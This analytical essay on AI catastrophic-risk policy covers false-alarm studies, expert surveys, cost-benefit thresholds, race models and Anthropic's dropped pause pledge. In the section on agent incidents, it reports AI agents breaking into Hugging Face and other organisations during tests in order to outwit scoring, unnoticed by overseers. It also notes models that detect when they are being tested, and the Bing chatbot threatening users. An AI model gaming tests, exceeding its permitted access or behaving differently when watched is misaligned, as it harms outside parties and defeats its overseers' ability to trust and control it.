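The European Environment Agency's claim that false alarms are rare rests mainly on one study. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature for cases that somebody had called an overreaction, and interviewed experts on regulation. They found 88 cases, most of them in a few books and articles critical of precaution.

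Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if a public authority had imposed a measure to reduce the risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and finally for articles in scientific journals. A count of the cases they list follows.

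| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm that no authority acted on | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution that creates another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

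The other three false alarms concerned food. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest as it had the year before. The fungus returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, but scientists now think the mechanism does not apply to humans. For about twenty years, American regulators also stopped approving new uses of radiation to kill germs in food, though later reviews found such food safe to eat.

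Louis Anthony Cox, an expert on risk analysis, thought the study was a good idea but objected to how the researchers had classified the cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that they had called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of any harm. In some cases, he said, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. In others, they took a statistical association for a proven cause, or counted a risk as real because nobody knew a safe level of exposure. He wrote that even a nonexistent risk can be classified as real under criteria like these, which could explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

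Hansen and Tickner class acid rain, which Cox's abstract does not mention, as a real risk because it harmed sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Most forests showed no known damage. Classing the risk as real does not show whether it was as large as people had feared, or whether the response was proportionate.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, also pointed out in an article published by Cambridge Network that the 67% threshold depended on the researchers' own judgement, and that the study's definition excluded scares on which no regulator had acted. The article wrongly says that the study left the question of MMR and autism open, but it is right that a scare can do harm even when no regulator acts on it. Many British parents refused the vaccine although the authorities kept recommending it.

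Hansen and Tickner concede that others might classify some cases differently, but they stand by their main result. Part of that result holds up, because critics had listed ozone depletion and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms, and both dangers are well established. A long list of supposed overreactions is therefore poor evidence that governments overreact.

The claim that false alarms are rare is weaker. If all 32 disputed cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list, even without reclassifying any of the "real" risks. Nor can anyone use a list of complaints about regulation to calculate how often warnings in general are wrong. The agency collected its missed alarms differently, so the two totals are not comparable.

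The study is more useful for judging the harm that false alarms do. In all four cases, the harm was mainly economic, although the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths. Most of the measures were narrow, and Hansen and Tickner note that alternatives such as better hygiene limited the harm from not irradiating food. If warnings about AI proved false, the harm from having required audits would be closer to that of the saccharin labels than the harm from having banned the most capable models would be.

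### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Since some warnings are right and others wrong, it would help to be able to tell them apart beforehand. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy proposed a way to do so in their book *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke explained their checklist to Big Think. It has four parts:

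1. **The warner.** A Cassandra is a recognised expert who relies on data, has usually never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm.
2. **The audience.** Decision-makers are likely to ignore a warning if nobody is clearly in charge, if it disrupts their plans, or if they do not understand the subject.
3. **The danger.** People find a danger hard to accept if it is complex, has never happened before, would require enormous changes, or sounds like a film.
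4. **The critics.** It is a bad sign if critics dismiss the warning without disputing the data, or if an industry pays them.

Clarke's example of an unsuitable audience is the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, went to the commission six times with mathematical evidence that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, but the lawyers there did not follow the mathematics.

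The checklist mixes two questions. Its items about the warner and the critics are some evidence of whether a warning is right, while those about the audience and the danger mostly help predict whether people will ignore it. For example, an asteroid impact and an alien invasion both sound like films, which may lead people to ignore warnings about them but is no reason to believe in either danger.

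Clarke and Eddy applied the checklist to AI in 2017, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. Clarke told Big Think that AI might start writing complex software that people could not understand. GeekWire called Yudkowsky a divisive figure and reported that he was fairly sure he would fail to make AI safe. Yudkowsky then met the checklist's condition of personal responsibility, but his case rested much more on argument than on data.

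The people warning about AI now fit the profile better than they used to. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the most respected experts in the field, neither was known for predicting disasters, and Hinton quit his job to speak freely. They can also cite tests of real models, though they still have to rely on argument to get from those results to a catastrophe.

The result for the critics is mixed. Donald Trump called the fears a hoax, the kind of dismissal Clarke distrusts, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument in detail and have changed their minds on some points. The commercial interests are also less clear than they were with tobacco, because companies that sell AI are among those giving the warnings. The audience and the danger fit the pattern of an ignored warning almost fully. The checklist therefore gives some confidence that the warnings will be neglected, but only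 moderate support for the warnings themselves.

Even that moderate support may be overstated, because Clarke and Eddy built the checklist from cases whose outcomes they already knew. The book's seven historical case studies were all "accurate visions of looming disasters", according to Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017). Such cases can show what correct warners have in common, but not whether mistaken warners share those features.

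Suppose that 10 of 100 warnings are correct, and that 9 of the 10 correct warners fit the profile. If 27 of the 90 mistaken warners also fit it, a warner who fits has a 25% chance of being right (9 ÷ 36). If 81 of them fit it, the chance is 10%, the same as without the profile. Clarke and Eddy did not measure how many mistaken warners fit the profile.

The swine flu campaign suggests that the number may be high. The officials who recommended it were leading experts, used the best available data, recognised a pattern and felt responsible for acting. Some of their critics hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money instead of discussing the virus. The checklist would probably have favoured the officials, even though they were wrong.

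A related difficulty is that so many people make predictions that some will be right by chance. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says the checklist should make it possible to recognise a Cassandra in advance. A reader, Ralph Gonzalez, replied that he could start a blog for every large city, predict an economic slump in each, and be right about a few without deserving to be called a genius.

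Clarke also proposes a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no part of government is handling. If such an office recorded every serious warning when it arrived, including those that later proved wrong, its records would gradually provide the comparison the checklist lacks.

### When warning shots have led to treaties

Even a correct warning followed by a frightening event may not lead to international action. The ozone hole and Chernobyl quickly led to treaties, but Three Mile Island led to none. SARS led only to a revision of existing rules, and Covid led to a weak agreement after more than three years. Five conditions seem to explain most of the difference. The table shows how far each was met in the three older cases and where AI stood in early December 2026.

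| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution that can prepare a treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear attribution of the harm | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Political alignment | No | Yes | Yes | Slight |
| Solutions ready to adopt | For one country | Yes | Yes | Partly |

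AI does not fully meet any of the five. National safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report provide expertise, but no body has both that expertise and the standing to bring rival powers together and draft a treaty. Companies traced the agent incidents of 2026 to their own models, but attribution would have been much harder if an unknown person had been running an open-weight model. None of the incidents did serious damage in several countries at once.

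The United States and China are politically aligned on little beyond their incident hotline. Outside evaluation and incident reporting could be adopted now, but nobody has yet shown how to verify a limit on the pace of AI research.

The five conditions have the same weakness as Clarke and Eddy's checklist, because both come from a few cases with known outcomes. Political alignment is also close to circular as a condition, since signing a treaty is itself a form of alignment. Comparing the two nuclear accidents is still useful. The IAEA existed in both 1979 and 1986, so an institution alone was not enough, and the fallout over Europe probably explains much of the difference in how governments responded.

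Governments can build an institution and prepare solutions before cross-border harm occurs. The IAEA published voluntary guidelines before Chernobyl, and negotiators worked from them after the accident. Governments could now draft a similar agreement on reporting AI incidents, and the American–Chinese hotline already covers part of the subject.

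## Whether uncertainty is what holds preparedness back

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill on catastrophic AI risk, saying the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements.

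Governments may have taken few precautions because experts disagree about the danger. If so, they will take more once the evidence improves. Experts do disagree enormously, but that is a good reason to wait only if a measure would be worth taking on some estimates of the danger and not on others. In 2026, a series of accidents also gave governments some of the evidence they had asked for.

### How far experts disagree

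The broadest comparison of AI risks is a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm for the five years to 2030.

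On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (more than a million deaths, for example) if companies and governments carried on as before. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, averaged about 17%. The experts mostly agreed on the typical level of harm but split sharply on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

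AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers in general rather than risk specialists. In December 2024, it sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% answered. It published the results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

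People who cite this result sometimes leave out part of the question. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts and superforecasters from May and June 2026. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions but need not know much about AI. The two groups largely agreed about the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four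 chance it would happen by 2031. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

Some of the apparent disagreement between surveys comes from asking about different outcomes, as the table shows.

| Group asked | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on AI risk, Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | 10% (median) |
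| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity killed, if AI progresses slowly | 2030 | 0.08% (median) |
| The same experts | The same, if AI progresses rapidly | 2030 | 1% (median) |
| The same experts | The same, if AI progresses rapidly | 2100 | 10% (median) |

But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a newspaper poll that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

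### What the estimates are worth

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to resolve such differences with a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Excluding seven people who answered zero, 5% of participants put the chance below one in a million and 5% put it above 37%.

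Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. But the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' mistake is therefore a stronger reason to distrust their dates for new capabilities than their estimates of harm.

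Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question as AI Impacts' respondents, gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event began. AI Impacts' sample is far better, but about 90% of the people it invited did not reply. The respondents who gave at least a 10% chance make up about 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what most of the others think.

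The wording of a question can also change the results. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how an earlier round framed its extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is because of misunderstandings.

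Answers to an open question give a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the wording of one question as "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

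The surveys show that many informed people do not consider the risk negligible, but cannot show how large it is. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants gave lower estimates partly because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A government that cites such an estimate as a reason not to make those rules undermines one of the estimate's assumptions.

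### Which measures pay at which probabilities

The expected-loss rule shows where these disagreements matter. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people would die. Valuing each life at only $1 million, a tenth of the figure American agencies use, puts the loss at $800 trillion. A measure is then worth taking if the probability of that loss is above

cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × $800 trillion).

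The costs and shares below are guesses for illustration, because nobody has measured them. The shares for the cheaper measures are deliberately small.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.0125% |
| Outside audits of developers | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Emergency plans and exercises | $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
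| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | $50 billion | 5% | 0.125% |
| Several years' halt to frontier development | $3 trillion | 50% | 0.75% |

The experts' median estimates for 2030 were 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Reports, audits and emergency plans are worth their cost at either estimate. The defences and the halt are worth their cost only at 1%, though the defences would also stop human attackers. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject every measure in the table. But they might still want incident reports and emergency plans for smaller disasters, which both experts and superforecasters consider more likely than not by 2050.

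If a halt in one country moved the research elsewhere and removed only 5% of the risk instead of 50%, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 7.5%. Experts disagree on the facts that would determine how much risk a halt removes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 46% expected that only a few actors would still be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Limits on developers would be much easier to enforce if only a few actors could build frontier AI.

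Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, but they did ask the experts to imagine that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to 12%. Even for the smallest loss that counted as catastrophic, $100 billion, that reduction is worth

0.095 × $100 billion = $9.5 billion.

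The figure is rough, since the experts may have imagined different measures, but it suggests they think ordinary precautions would remove a good part of the risk.

Researchers also agree more about some measures than about the danger. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of respondents preferred faster progress over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% preferred slower progress, but 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Uncertainty can therefore explain the lack of a halt to AI development much better than the lack of cheap precautions.

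### The evidence dilemma

For the more expensive measures, governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them no time to act. The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but the technologies he described became hard to control gradually, as people came to depend on them, whereas an AI model may gain a dangerous ability between one version and the next.

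The report's first edition, in January 2025, described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can agree on safeguards in advance and apply them when tests reveal a particular danger. They can also require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release rather than safeguards.

Both depend on tests that people can trust. According to Transformer, the 2026 edition warns that testing before release is becoming harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would produce reassuring results even if it were dangerous. Waiting is therefore less likely to bring better evidence in time.

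### Asking for evidence as a way to delay

Casper and colleagues argue that governments may have to regulate to get the evidence they want. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

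They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of them fully in place and five partly in place in February 2025. Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government institute. California has since adopted several, including incident reporting.

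Without such rules, companies have reasons not to produce the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email in court. A regulator who waits for companies to volunteer evidence may therefore underestimate the danger.

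Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay rules. Casper and colleagues print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco next to the letter from Lofgren and her colleagues, at first without saying who wrote each. The doctor opposed acting without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped it delay action, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

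The resemblance, though striking, does not show that the members of Congress were wrong or insincere. Asking for better evidence would have been sensible before requiring warning labels on saccharin. A fairer test is whether people who ask for evidence support ways of getting it. Newsom passes this test, because a year after his veto he signed SB 53, a law made up largely of process rules. Casper and colleagues criticise 17 academics who want a high standard of evidence for far-reaching policies, and they note that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to industry. But the academics also called for a registry, incident reports and monitoring, though they did not specify what regulators should do.

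The reply is that rules written in ignorance can miss their target or do harm. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises the opponents' case that premature rules would forfeit AI's benefits and give up strategic ground to China. The EU AI Act's exclusion of unreleased research models may be an example of a rule that missed its target, since the most serious accident so far happened during a test in 2026.

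This applies to process rules too, since most of the EU's duties are process rules. Casper and colleagues say a badly drawn registration rule would make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a downside they call practically negligible. That is fair for registration, but less so for all 15 measures together. Outside assessments are costly, and long documents may reassure officials who cannot judge their contents. These are good reasons to review the rules often, as California requires for its main definitions, but weaker reasons to have none, because officials would then learn about the technology even more slowly.

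### What the agent incidents settled

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers running the test did not know, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose was to find out how the test was scored and outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

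Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents removed some reasonable doubts. Until then, most examples of models disobeying their developers came from staged experiments, and a sceptic could say that real systems would behave differently or that developers would notice in time. Large numbers of agents then harmed a real company while pursuing a goal nobody had set them, and the people in charge did not notice. Several developers reported such cases, so one company's carelessness does not fully explain them.

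The agents were trying to beat a test, not to take control of anything, and they caused no deaths. The episode also left open whether more capable agents would do much worse and whether developers could contain them with better engineering. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). TVW reports that Yann LeCun has called such fears overblown and considers centralised control of AI the greater danger.

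Reasonable people can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose that such a break-in had a 90% chance of happening by mid-2026 if a catastrophic loss of control lies ahead, and a 30% chance if it does not. The break-in should then triple each observer's odds of catastrophe. Someone who started at 10% should move to 25%, and someone who started at 0.1% to 0.3%, so the gap between them barely narrows in relative terms.

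A small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October is consistent with this. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. That looks like more support for restraint than AI Impacts found in 2024, but the samples and questions differ too much to measure a change.

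### Whether action followed the evidence

If uncertainty were the main obstacle, new evidence should have led to new measures fairly quickly, and to some extent it did. OpenAI paused part of its development. California's governor, who had asked for evidence two years earlier, signed two more safety bills. The European Commission used its existing powers to demand information.

The White House had also reacted quickly to an earlier scare. After reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed, it issued an order on voluntary early government access to new models, TechTarget reports. But officials seem to act on evidence mainly when the danger fits a category they already handle, such as cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI has no established place in government.

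If uncertainty were what holds preparedness back, the measures still missing should be the ones that only a high probability of catastrophe would justify. Some are, such as a long halt or a ban on superintelligence, and it is unsurprising that these haven't been adopted when researchers disagree about the right pace. But the United States also lacks a federal duty to report incidents, compulsory outside audits and an emergency plan, all of which would be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe were low.

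Uncertainty also doesn't explain why governments with the same evidence responded differently. The EU and California used or extended their legal powers, while the Trump administration's stated reason for not slowing down was that China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That reason would still apply if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe. Four months is a short time for a legislature, so the lack of a federal law is weaker evidence of what holds preparedness back than the reasons officials give.

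Weak preparedness also causes some of the remaining uncertainty. The public knows how many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI chose to invite investigators. Another developer could have kept them out, and the public might never have learned of an incident that affected only that developer's own computers. Compulsory reports and inspections would give experts data on how often such incidents happen.

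## Whether commercial incentives are what hold preparedness back

In September 2026 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said developers carry on despite the risk because of commercial incentives and their belief that they are racing less responsible rivals, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Either motive can exist without the other. A developer with no interest in money might still race if it distrusted its rivals, and one without rivals might still neglect safety if other people would suffer most of the damage.

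### What a company loses by slowing down alone

Suppose two companies can each be cautious or race. If both are cautious, each earns $50 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both companies' profits is 1%. If only one races, it earns $80 billion, the cautious one earns $10 billion, and the risk is 8%. If both race, they earn $50 billion each, but the risk is 10%. These figures are invented. Multiplying each profit by the chance that no catastrophe happens gives the expected profits, in billions of dollars, with A's first:

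| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 49.5 and 49.5 | 9.2 and 73.6 |
| A races | 73.6 and 9.2 | 45 and 45 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with less than if both had been cautious. If A then slows down alone, its expected profit falls from $45 billion to $9.2 billion, while the risk falls only from 10% to 8%.

A penalty for racing would have to exceed $35.8 billion to make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the maximum European fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1 billion for the company.

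Ending the rivalry would not be enough either. By racing, the two companies together give up $9 billion of expected profit. If a catastrophe would also do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, the extra risk costs outsiders an expected $900 billion. A merged company would not race, but it would bear only about a hundredth of the harm its carelessness could cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, similarly separates the contest for the prize from the danger each developer imposes on others.

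So far the companies have counted a catastrophe only as lost profit, but their leaders might die in it. Suppose each company's leaders consider it as bad as losing a further $1 trillion. If the rival is cautious, a company now values caution at $39.5 billion and racing at −$6.4 billion. If the rival races, it values caution at −$70.8 billion and racing at −$55 billion. Each company does best by copying the other, so proof that the rival is being cautious could encourage caution more than a fine would.

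*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is against a competitor's own interest because it increases the dangers, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring less benefit than it appears to.

People seem to copy their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. The participants risked far less than a company does, but the result suggests that the developer in second place may need more watching than the leader.

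### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
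3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

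*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to 1 or more, they choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill, or everyone's. With *µ* = 2, so that skill can add twice as much to a score as recklessness can, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill known |
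|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and additional competitors increase the risk in these cases. Surprisingly, information about rivals also increases it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take chances.

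The percentages are not a forecast of what will happen with AI. The model assumes a single race with one winner, no regulator and no customers who prefer a safe product. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release one AI system after another and can react to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. A slower pace is harder to sustain in that model when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Its assumptions are closer to the present industry, so the older model's result is a poor argument for secrecy.

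### Anthropic's dropped pledge

If the race argument is right, a company's promise to pause even if its rivals don't will not last. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

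Anthropic's reasoning is close to the two-company example. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have catastrophic risk under control, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic says it fears.

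A company would write a policy like this whether it wanted to slow down only alongside others or wanted an excuse not to slow down. Anthropic later agreed to admit outside evaluators, which counts in its favour because they produce the evidence on which such promises depend. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages further loosening. Anthropic's example matters because 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like its first one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

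Other developers had given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic drew more criticism because it had made stronger commitments.

Competition was also only part of the explanation that Anthropic (2026) published with the new policy. Anthropic wrote that tests had often failed to settle whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security services. Anthropic has an interest in spreading the blame, but the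 previous section's evidence supports what it wrote about tests.

### A share sale and its prospectus

Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November 2026, a record for a first public offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Mint reports. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, so the warning alone doesn't show how worried Anthropic is.

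The passages about money in Anthropic's draft prospectus reveal more about its incentives. Customers pay for what they use, while many of the company's computing costs are fixed. Slower growth than expected could therefore strain its finances and make a default more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. One contract, for computing power from SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. The company also told investors that new models drive revenue, and that continuous, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier.

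However, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale, so it could probably afford a delay of some months. A delay of years would leave it paying for computing power without the growth it had counted on.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the damage exceeds what a company and its insurers can pay, a court cannot make the company bear the full cost, even by bankrupting it. Liability therefore gives companies a better incentive to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face than to prevent the worst outcomes.

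Investors added to the pressure. In the two trading days after Amodei's September essay, the Nasdaq 100 index of large American companies lost more than $600 billion, as traders feared that slower development would reduce chip sales. The Hindustan Times attributes the later recovery in share prices to assurances from Amodei and Altman that their companies would not invest less, and to enthusiasm for a new Meta product.

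### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National reports that at least 80 people signed it, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed.

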